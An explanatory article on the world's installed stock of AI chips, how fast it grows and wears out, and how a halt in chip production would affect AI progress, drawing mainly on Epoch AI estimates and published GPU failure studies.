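# Installed AI chips, their wear, and how a halt in chip production would affect AI progress

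## Why does AI computing continue after chip production stops?

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for the massive parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. A war, an embargo or a treaty could therefore cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, but most of those already installed in data centres would keep running.

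In 2022, a reader of an online essay about Taiwan's chip industry asked whether it would matter much if a government attacked chip factories to pause AI, given all the chips already in the world. The reader saw that the answer depends on how one year's output compares with all earlier production, and tried some arithmetic. If the world's computing power doubles every 18 months, the last 18 months of production make up half the total, the 18 months before that make up a quarter, and so on, so the latest period must equal all earlier production combined. The reader found this too extreme to believe and concluded that the world's stock of computing power could not really be doubling that fast.

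The doubt was wrong for AI chips, though it may have been sound for computers in general. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. Adding up its sales estimates for all the large designers gives a stock that more than tripled in the year to September 2025. Most of the stock is therefore young and should have years of use left, but a halt in chip production would also mean losing a great deal of growth.

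### Stock and shipments

AI chips differ so much that counting them is a poor way to measure computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales, converts them all into H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion multiplies the number of chips of each type by the ratio of that chip's peak speed to the H100's, measured in 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

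The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. Memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on an index that includes these factors, capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year when ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, a year without new chips would mean losing more growth than the count of H100-equivalents suggests.

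The installed stock is the total capacity of AI chips in working data centres at a given moment. Shipments are the capacity of new chips delivered over a period. The two are related by simple bookkeeping:

next year's stock = this year's stock − failures + shipments

A full production halt sets shipments to zero, and a partial halt cuts them sharply. Neither reduces this year's stock of chips, which is used to train models and answer users. The working stock could grow for some months after the factories stopped, because delivered chips take time to install and bring online. The sum leaves out this delay and treats every delivered chip as installed at once.

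This makes a halt in chip production unlike a halt in gas deliveries. A power station burns its gas and needs more the next day, whereas a data centre can use the same chips again. It needs electricity (about 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load), cooling and maintenance every day. Chip factories supply none of these except some spare parts for maintenance. A war that halted chip production might also damage power supplies and data centres, but that would be a separate loss.

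### Effective compute

AI progress also depends on the methods that run on the chips. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of AI performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs or training methods. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it can rise while the number of chips stays the same.

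Suppose a company needs all of its 1,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days to train a model of a certain quality, and then chip shipments stop. A year later, 50 of the 1,000 have broken, but the company's researchers have found methods that need only a third of the computation. The remaining 950 can now do work that would have taken 2,850 under the old methods. The company's effective compute has nearly tripled without any new chips, and it can train a model of the same quality in ten and a half days.

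If there had been no halt and the company's chip stock had grown 2.5-fold over the same year, its effective compute would have reached 7,500. The company therefore has far more effective compute than it had a year ago, but only 38% of what it could have expected without the halt. Anyone who claims that a halt would "stop" AI, or would hardly affect it, should say whether they are comparing with the year before or with a world without the halt.

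The example also assumes that efficiency triples whether or not new chips arrive. This is disputable, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments that need computation. The share of total computation used for these experiments is called experimental compute. If finding better methods requires ever more of it, a halt would also slow algorithmic progress, and the company would end the year with less than 2,850.

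### Three meanings of depreciation

People often describe how long AI chips last by how fast they "depreciate", but that word covers three different things, and only one of them reduces computing power.

Capacity leaves the installed stock through failure, when a chip or a part it cannot run without breaks permanently. The failure rate is the share of installed capacity lost this way each year. A fault that a technician can repair interrupts work but does not count towards the failure rate.

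A working chip becomes obsolete when it loses value because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 had in 2016, but it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That made the P100 a bad buy, though it still ran as fast as before. Epoch AI also reports that the last frontier model (one of the largest of its time) trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs.

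Chips leave frontier training because better ones arrive, and they remain in wide use afterwards, so the world would still have useful chips four years into a halt. An operator who is short of electricity may have good reason to unplug a working A100 and use its power for a B200, which does roughly three times as much computation per watt. In a full halt, no more B200s would arrive once the last deliveries were in place, so the operator would keep using the A100.

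Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its books. A company that pays $34,000 for an H100 and chooses five years records a cost of $6,800 a year. The chip's book value reaches zero at the end of the fifth year, but the chip keeps computing as before. Choosing six years instead would change the company's reported profits without affecting its computing power.

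Analysts can ignore chip failures while the installed stock is doubling or tripling. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because AI hardware generally lasts several years (the exact figure is disputed) and new deliveries far outnumber the losses. For the same reason, it calls the effect of depreciation "negligible" in its estimate of how fast the total is growing. Once shipments stop, new chips no longer offset the losses, and failure becomes the main thing that changes the size of the stock.

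### Level shocks and growth shocks

A loss of chips can set AI back in two ways. A level shock puts a quantity below its old path, but its growth rate recovers. A growth shock permanently lowers the growth rate, so the gap to the old path keeps widening. Over a long period, the kind of shock matters more than the size of the initial loss.

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every year. In the level shock below, it stays flat for one year and then resumes doubling. In the growth shock, it grows by only 50% each year from the start.

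| Year | Old path | Level shock | Growth shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 225 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 338 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 506 |

The level shock reduces the quantity more at first, but by the third year the growth shock reduces it more. Under the level shock, the quantity stays at half of its old path from the first year on, so it is always one year behind. Under the growth shock, it falls to 75% of the old path after one year, then to 56%, 42% and 32%, and the delay grows by about five months each year.

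The gap here is measured as a ratio. The absolute shortfall after a level shock also grows (100, then 200, 400 and 800), but only because everything in the example is growing. A level shock can also be temporary. If the quantity in the table had quadrupled in the second year, perhaps because factories worked through a backlog, it would have returned to its old path at 400.

A production halt is hard to classify as a level shock or a growth shock while it lasts. The stock of chips has stopped growing, so it falls further below its old path every month, as in a growth shock. If shipments later resume and the stock returns to its former rate of growth, the halt will have been a level shock, with its depth largely determined by how long the halt lasted. Effective compute depends on algorithms as well as chips, so it would keep growing, but more slowly, if the halt didn't affect algorithmic progress.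 Its growth would slow more if the halt also limited the experiments researchers could run.

### Baseline values

The baseline values used here are 2.5-fold annual growth in the stock of installed chips when production is normal, a 5% annual loss of capacity to failures, and a 3-fold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency. These round numbers are illustrative. Each could be wrong by enough to change the results, and readers can substitute their own.

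The 2.5 approximates Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is the growth rate of shipments, not of the installed stock. But if shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long enough, cumulative shipments and the stock will grow at the same rate.

The 5% is based on the general observation that AI hardware lasts for several years and only a small part of it breaks each year, rather than on any single measurement. It is probably the least reliable figure over long periods. At a constant 5% a year, half of the stock would still be working after thirteen and a half years, which is a long time for hardware that runs day and night, so the value suits the first years of a halt better than the later ones.

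The factor of 3 approximates estimates, made mostly for language models, that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by about two thirds a year. Researchers made those estimates while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so the estimates alone cannot establish what would happen without that growth.

How much a halt would slow AI progress therefore depends on how fast the stock of installed chips was growing before shipments stopped, how fast it shrinks afterwards, and whether algorithms keep improving without more chips.

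## How large is the installed stock, and how fast is it growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the large chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, more than half of them during that year. Most designers publish their revenue but not the number of chips they ship, so Epoch inferred the total from accounts, prices and occasional remarks by executives.

Two of Epoch AI's figures imply a newer total of 32 or 33 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. The chips sold by the middle of 2025 come to a little over 12 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and adding two quarters of shipments at the recent trend gives nearly the same total. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur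 and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for a lower figure of about 20 million, but that is a number of chips, and a recent Nvidia chip counts as about two and a half H100-equivalents.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the total, and its accounts are the best evidence available. The company reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models with the help of Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price to estimate the number sold.

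Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. If 97% of this came from hardware, the H100 and the closely related H200 made up 80% of hardware revenue, and each chip sold for about $28,000, then Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of them. Epoch AI's full quarterly model gives an estimate of 2.7 million for 2024.

The price is the least certain number in this calculation, because Epoch AI has to piece it together from press reports and analysts' estimates. If the true average price was 20% lower than estimated, Nvidia sold 25% more chips than estimated. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Huang's numbers amount to about 8% more capacity,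 in H100-equivalents, than the model's.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that manages their production. Epoch AI estimates that roughly $12 billion of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 came from Google. It also estimates each chip's price from its production cost and Broadcom's likely profit margin, which gives about $12,000 for a TPUv7 that costs Broadcom about $5,000. Other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

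Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large data centres and assumptions about how many of the chips were elsewhere. It cut that figure after Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million. The correction lowered the world total by only about 4%, because a Trainium2 counts as two thirds of an H100 and Amazon's chips are a small part of the total. The numbers for Huawei, China's leading designer, are also uncertain. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI omits the chips of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and some start-ups, which it believes make up less than 10% of world capacity.

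The high end of the 90% interval is about twice the low end for most of Epoch AI's estimates. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel in the total unless they share a cause, such as a price that is wrong in every quarter. An error of the same proportion in every year would not change the stock's growth rate or age, and the proportional effect of a halt depends much more on those than on the stock's total size.

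Epoch AI's total includes retired chips, but this makes little difference so far. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the other designers. The chips they list from before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. If the owners had scrapped all of them, more than 18 million H100-equivalents would remain.

### Chips sold and chips running

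Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are ready to install. They may not run until months later, because the data centre needs space, cooling and a great deal of electricity for them. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, an article in The Decoder about an earlier version of the total, puts the hardware's power requirement at more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City.

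If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, or about 12 million. (The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to 16.5 and 12.6 million, but they still contain the higher count for Trainium2. Amazon's own figure takes about half a million off each.)

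The data also don't clearly separate chips sold from chips running. Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or were working. Epoch AI's models for Google and AMD start from revenue, which doesn't show when the chips went into service.

At the end of 2025, buyers had received between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents that were not yet running. If shipments had stopped then, the running stock would still have grown to 20 million, either from 16 million over three months or from 12 million over six, before growth ended. Someone tracking only the running chips might not have noticed the halt until the spring or summer.

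### Growth of shipments and growth of the stock

Epoch AI has published several growth rates besides the 2.5-fold annual growth in shipments used for the baseline value. Some describe the chips sold in each quarter and others describe all the chips sold so far, which makes the rates look inconsistent.

Quarterly shipments grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, Epoch AI reports, because Nvidia's H100 arrived just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for computing power. An older figure of 3.3-fold a year comes from a single trend line that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025. The figure averages the 2023 rush with the slower growth that followed, so it overstates current growth.

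Growth in the accumulated total has taken longer to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the total tripled in 2025, when new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. The table below adds up the quarterly estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The final total, in the last row, is calculated from Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth.

| Period | Total sold at start | Total sold at end | Growth |
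|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 6.9 | about 20 | 2.9× |
| Year to June 2026 | about 12.5 | about 32.5 | 2.6× |

The growth for 2023 is too high, because the records leave out chips from before 2022. The later rows show that the 2023 rush kept affecting the total's growth after the rush ended. A year's growth factor is one plus the ratio of that year's shipments to the total at the start of the year. In 2024 the designers shipped 5.3 million H100-equivalents, compared with only 1.6 million in all earlier sales, so the total more than quadrupled. By 2025 the total was much larger, and shipments of about 13 million only tripled it. As the total grew relative to annual shipments, its growth rate moved towards that of shipments. The tripling in 2025 and the 2.6-fold growth in the following year are therefore compatible with shipments growing about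 2.5-fold a year throughout.

The baseline value of 2.5 may be slightly too high for the coming years. The last row of the table implies that shipments in the year to June 2026 were about 2.2 times those of the year before. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had started to ship Blackwell's successor, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026. More recent news from Google suggests faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is about as much as all the designers together shipped in the last quarter of 2024.

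### The age of the stock

A steady growth rate determines how old the stock is. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it was 1/2.5, or 40%, of its present size a year ago, and the other 60% has arrived since. Two years ago it was 1/2.5², or 16%, of its present size, so 84% has arrived in the last two years. In general, if failures are ignored,

share shipped in the last *n* years = 1 − 1/2.5ⁿ

By this formula, 94% of the stock is less than three years old, half is less than about nine months old, and the average age is 13 months. The real stock is a little younger, because it grew faster in the past. At the end of 2025, about 65% of the capacity sold was less than a year old, and 92% was less than two years old. These figures are shares of capacity. Old chips make up a larger share of the chip count than of capacity, because each has less capacity.

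The stock stays young only because so many new chips arrive. If chip production stopped completely, the average age would rise by almost a year each year. After three years, the average chip would be about four years old and no working chip would be less than three years old, so the failure rate of old chips would apply to the whole stock.

### Memory and the links between chips

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, which is often not what limits a chip during inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far, called the cache, from memory. The size of the memory limits how many users' caches fit at once, and its bandwidth limits how quickly the chips can read them. The largest models do not fit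 on a single chip, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. Google Cloud's customer guide *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that slow memory can hold back a chip with a high advertised speed.

AI agents put particular strain on memory, because an agent that works on a task for hours builds up a long record that it uses at every step. SemiAnalysis compares chips by replaying real sessions of coding agents. Most of each request in these sessions is already cached and needs no new calculation, so the results depend on how much cached data the system can hold and how fast it can move that data, as well as on raw speed.

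Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, estimates how many requests of this kind a chip can serve at the same time. The standard request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Installed capacity grew 4.6-fold on this index but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, attributes the gap mainly to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which provides about half of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity for running agents. The GB300, a late Blackwell model, scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index but performs only about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations. The 90% interval for the growth in agent capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, so uncertainty about shipments cannot explain the gap.

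A halt in chip production would reduce capacity for running agents more than arithmetic capacity, because it cuts off better designs as well as additional chips. If shipments had stopped in mid-2025 and no chips had failed, a year later the world would have had 38% of its actual arithmetic capacity (1/2.6), but only 22% of its actual capacity for running agents (1/4.6).

A halt in the next few years would probably remove a smaller share of expected agent capacity than that, though still a larger share than a count of 8-bit operations would imply. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If that rate continues, annual growth in total agent capacity will gradually fall towards 3.3 times, just as growth in arithmetic capacity has fallen towards 2.5 times. A one-year halt would then leave 30% of the expected agent capacity,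 compared with 40% of the expected arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI expects slower growth because the step from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. In its model, Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, has about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

The index is calculated from specifications and does not account for software quality. In a check with Kimi K3, an openly available language model, the GB300 reached only about half of the calculated throughput. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Blackwell's lead over Hopper was even larger, at 20-fold. These results differ so much that the exact factor is doubtful, but they all show a much larger lead than peak arithmetic implies. The shortfall with Kimi K3 also suggests that operators could get more out of their existing chips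 during a halt. If better software closed the whole gap, a GB300 would serve that model about twice as fast.

Users may also notice a halt first when using agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that, on current trends, demand for work with long contexts will soon exceed what the available chips can serve. It predicts that prices for the best models will rise and ordinary users will shift to smaller ones. That forecast assumes that new chips keep arriving.

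### Owners and location

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models run them on chips that belong to someone else.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips, which may number in the hundreds of thousands but probably not in the millions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, along with chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.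 A separate calculation based on what China's AI models would need gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident of the result only to within a factor of ten.

A full halt would largely lock in these shares. While the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that starts late can catch up by buying a large part of one year's output. Once shipments stop, it can only buy or rent chips that someone else already has. In a partial halt that spared Chinese factories, China could still add to its stock, but from a low base. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of that year's world total.

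## How fast would existing chips wear out?

If chip production halted, the installed chips would probably lose around 5% of their capacity a year at first, and more once most of them were over four or five years old. There is little evidence for a more exact figure, because operators of AI data centres often publish how many faults interrupt their work but rarely how many chips they throw away. Many faults go away when someone restarts the machine, so faults are much more common than dead chips.

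### Faults in large clusters

Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 language models on up to 16,384 H100s. In 54 days of that run, 419 unexpected faults interrupted training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. If each of those 220 faults hit a different chip, 1.3% of the chips failed in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year.

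The 9% figure is probably too high as an estimate of permanent losses. Meta counted every fault that stopped the run, and even a minor fault can stop it, because thousands of GPUs work in step and all have to wait if one stops. Only three interruptions needed much work by engineers, and software dealt with the rest. Some of the 220 chips may still have been beyond repair, because software can restart a run on a spare server and leave the faulty one for technicians, but others probably needed only a reset.

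A more recent Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs had fewer faults of this kind. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and attribute 30% of them to the GPUs' memory or processors. If each server held eight GPUs, that comes to about 3% of the GPUs a year. But the same paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU. Some servers also fail repeatedly. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

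*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two other Meta clusters, which had 24,000 A100s between them. It counts the equipment failures that stopped jobs running on more than 128 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 such failures per 1,000 servers per day, and the smaller one had 2.3. If every failure had destroyed a server, the average server in the larger cluster would have lasted five months.

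Most of these failures clearly did no such damage. One wave came from a bug in the GPUs' driver software, and another from network links on a handful of servers. Over the year, the rate on the larger cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. It sometimes rose just because Meta had added an automatic check that detected previously unnoticed faults.

The newer Blackwell chips also have many faults that a restart can clear. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200s that had 17 failures in 55 days, or 22 a year for every 100 GPUs. Ten of the failures produced an Nvidia error code. The listed remedies for those codes are to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, rather than replace the chip.

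### Records over several years

Longer records come from scientific supercomputers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation for 848 A40 and A100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It reports 63,253 errors, more than half of them from a single faulty GPU.

Far fewer GPUs had serious faults. Three kinds of serious memory error affected six, four and four GPUs, and Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced most of these GPUs. In another 31 cases, the server lost contact with a GPU. If all 45 cases involved different GPUs and all were fatal, Delta lost about 2.3% of its GPUs a year to these causes. Other faults may have led to replacements too. The GPUs were also busy only 40 to 50% of the time, so AI chips that are used more heavily might fail more often.

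The longest record is from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. It concerns two faults, a memory error affecting two bits at once and a lost connection between the GPU and its server. Either could lead to the GPU's replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

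*SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same records, counts only each GPU's first failure. Of 19,319 GPUs (the total exceeds 18,688 because it includes replacements), 3,093 had a memory failure first and 1,127 lost their connection first. These 4,220 failures affected 22% of the GPUs and, over roughly 100,000 GPU-years, come to about 4% a year. Oak Ridge replaced some GPUs before they failed, which may have lowered that rate.

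Heat made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom, and GPUs in the top third failed sooner than those in the bottom third. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the study's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom third still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in the lowest positions, but only a little over 60% did in the highest. If 95% of the GPUs in the highest positions also still worked after three years, the failure rate there rose from under 2% a year in the first three years to about 14% a year in the next three.

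*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also draws on Titan but assumes a much higher failure rate. It assumes that 30% of computing capacity fails each year, because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, roughly four fifths of them would have failed during their time in Titan, but according to the records, 22% did. The average probably leaves out the many GPUs that never failed.

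Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that the world had lost 7% of all the Nvidia computing capacity installed up to then, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. These losses accumulated over several years, but most of the stock was so new that the average chip had been in use for only about a year, so the totals are close to annual rates. Assuming a constant failure rate and a stock growing 2.3-fold a year, they correspond to losses of about 6% and 27% a year.

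The 5% baseline is therefore a little above the rate from Titan and well below the fault rate in the Llama 3 run. No AI operator's replacement records confirm it, and a true rate of 3% or 9% would not be surprising.

### Service lives

Some operators have run AI chips for much longer than the three years that pessimists often quote. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), citing the research firm Alpine Macro, reports that Google still runs TPUs that are seven or eight years old at full load. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of those servers may have been nearly six years old.

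Such examples show that chips can last this long, but they don't show how many failed. Amazon could have replaced many GPUs in servers it never retired, and Goedecke notes that the company might have had unused A100s in stock as replacements.

Goedecke traces the claim of "three years at most" to an anonymous Google engineer, quoted on social media from what was probably a paid interview. The engineer gave an opinion about heavily used chips but no failure data. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, but a lifespan can end when a working chip is retired as well as when a chip breaks. Goedecke argues that the Titan supercomputer could have kept running after 2019. Oak Ridge shut it down because newer hardware was a better use of money and staff. Its successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had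 to buy a second full set.

### Accounting lives and the dispute over them

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lists the accounting lives that companies were using in November 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, generally spread the cost of a server over six years. Two of CoreWeave's competitors were more cautious. Lambda used five years and Nebius used four. Amazon used three years until January 2020. The large companies moved to six before most of their spending on AI began, so they based that figure mainly on experience with ordinary servers.

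Critics say six years is far too long for AI chips, and some argue for two or three. If a company spreads the cost of its chips over six years when they are worth using for only three, it records half the true annual cost and overstates its early profits. Ma reports that the investor Michael Burry estimates large technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

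Defenders of the longer accounting lives reply that old chips move to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a chip spending two years training new models, two answering users' requests and two on work that can wait, such as processing data in bulk. Many of the companies SiliconANGLE writes about are its sponsors or clients, but it still expects the large cloud companies to shorten the accounting lives of their chips to five years. Alpine Macro adds that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was when new.

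*AI Chip Lifespans*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains why reselling used chips may not work. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and the market for second-hand chips is much smaller. Most businesses rent computing power and have no data centre to put a used H100 in. New chips also arrive every 12 to 18 months, which lowers the price of old ones before they are resold.

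CITP's best evidence is the price of renting a chip. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the peak and about $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 cost $1.35. CITP concludes that these prices cover little more than the cost of running the chips. But electricity can only be a small part of that cost, since a chip that draws 1,000 watts uses 10 cents' worth an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A stronger reason to retire old chips is that newer ones could earn far more with the same scarce power supply.

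The two sides therefore disagree about when a chip stops being worth running. CITP accepts that old chips will sell, and objects only that their prices will be too low to justify depreciating the chips over five or six years. Its argument does not imply that the chips will break after three years.

### Would old chips gain value in a halt?

CITP's argument depends on a steady supply of better chips, which a full halt would cut off. Even operators short of power would then keep their A100s. Power might also become easier to get, because new power stations and data centres could still open with few new chips to use them.

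How much the old chips gained in value would depend on demand. If people wanted to use AI more each year, as they do now, rents would rise because the number of chips would be fixed. If the halt came with a war or a financial crash, demand and rents might fall. Even then, owners would have little reason to scrap chips that earned more than they cost to run. Goedecke makes the same point about a collapse in AI investment, arguing that companies without the money for new chips would keep running the old ones.

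Old chips could still become less useful in some ways. Newer chips already in the stock would remain faster and more efficient, and the largest new models might need more memory than an A100 has. Developers would have good reason to keep memory needs down, since they could no longer count on better chips arriving by the time a model was ready. They would probably put more work into the kind of software improvements that Alpine Macro describes.

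A halt would therefore weaken the case for a chip life of two or three years, which rests mainly on obsolescence. The chips would be no more durable, but higher rental prices would make it worthwhile to repair machines that owners would otherwise throw away.

### Spare parts

The most serious objection to a loss rate of only 5% a year is that a halt in chip production might also stop the supply of repair parts. The rate assumes that operators can fix or replace everything around the GPU, and that only a dead GPU reduces the stock.

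Many faults start outside the GPU. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemons", servers that fail repeatedly, in Meta's two clusters. GPUs caused 28% of them, ordinary memory modules 21%, and the internal connections between components 15%. Network cards, power supplies and several other causes made up the rest. If a failed memory module or network card can't be replaced, a server with eight working GPUs could fail to start.

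A technician can't replace a GPU's own memory separately, because it sits in the same package as the processor. Nvidia builds spare rows of memory cells into each chip, and an A100 can replace up to 512 faulty rows with spares. When the spares in one part of the memory run out, the next fault there can put the whole GPU out of use.

Operators also depend on outside companies for repairs. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and the vendor had to repair many of the faults. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, reports that the schedules of outside service companies are the main limit on how quickly servers return to service.

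Slower repairs would reduce the number of working machines to a new stable level, but without repairs the number would keep falling. Suppose 2% of machines break down each month and need a vendor to fix them. If each repair takes one month, about 2% of the machines are away at any time. If parts become scarce and each repair takes six months, that share settles at about 11%. If parts run out completely, broken machines never return, so 22% of the stock is lost in the first year and less than half is left after three years.

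How likely this is depends on what caused the halt. A treaty that banned only new AI chips could leave memory modules, network cards and power supplies available, but a war around Taiwan could cut off many of these parts too.

### Two patterns of decay

The surviving share of the stock also depends on whether chips fail at random or at a certain age. In the simplest random pattern, 5% of the remaining capacity fails each year, whatever the chips' age, so the share left after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ.

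The opposite extreme is a fixed life, in which every chip works perfectly for exactly five years and then stops. After three years of a halt, only chips that were less than two years old when it began still work. In a stock that had grown 2.5-fold a year, those chips made up 85% of capacity at the start of the halt. (The earlier formula gives 84% because it also counts the few chips over five years old, which would already have stopped.) After four years, only chips that were less than a year old at the start still work, and after five years none do.

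| Years after shipments stop | Constant 5% loss | Fixed five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 85% |
| 4 | 81% | 61% |
| 5 | 77% | 0% |

The two patterns leave almost the same number of chips after three years, because the chips are so young when the halt begins. Someone planning for a halt of up to three years can therefore largely ignore the dispute about whether chips last five years or fifteen. But in the fifth year, the world would still have three quarters of its chips if they last fifteen years, and none if they last five.

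The evidence clearly favours chips being lost gradually rather than whole generations failing at the same age. Most of Titan's GPUs had no recorded failure in nearly seven years, and Google's oldest TPUs are still in use. If Amazon's claim is true, the first A100 servers have also been in service for more than five years.

But a constant rate is probably too optimistic after the first few years. In the warmer positions of Titan's bottom third, losses rose steeply after the third year. If AI chips followed the same pattern, they would lose a total of 5% in their first three years and 14% a year after that. A stock that had grown 2.5-fold a year before a halt would then keep 84% of its capacity after three years of the halt, 72% after four and 62% after five. After ten years it would keep 29%, compared with 60% if losses stayed at 5% a year.

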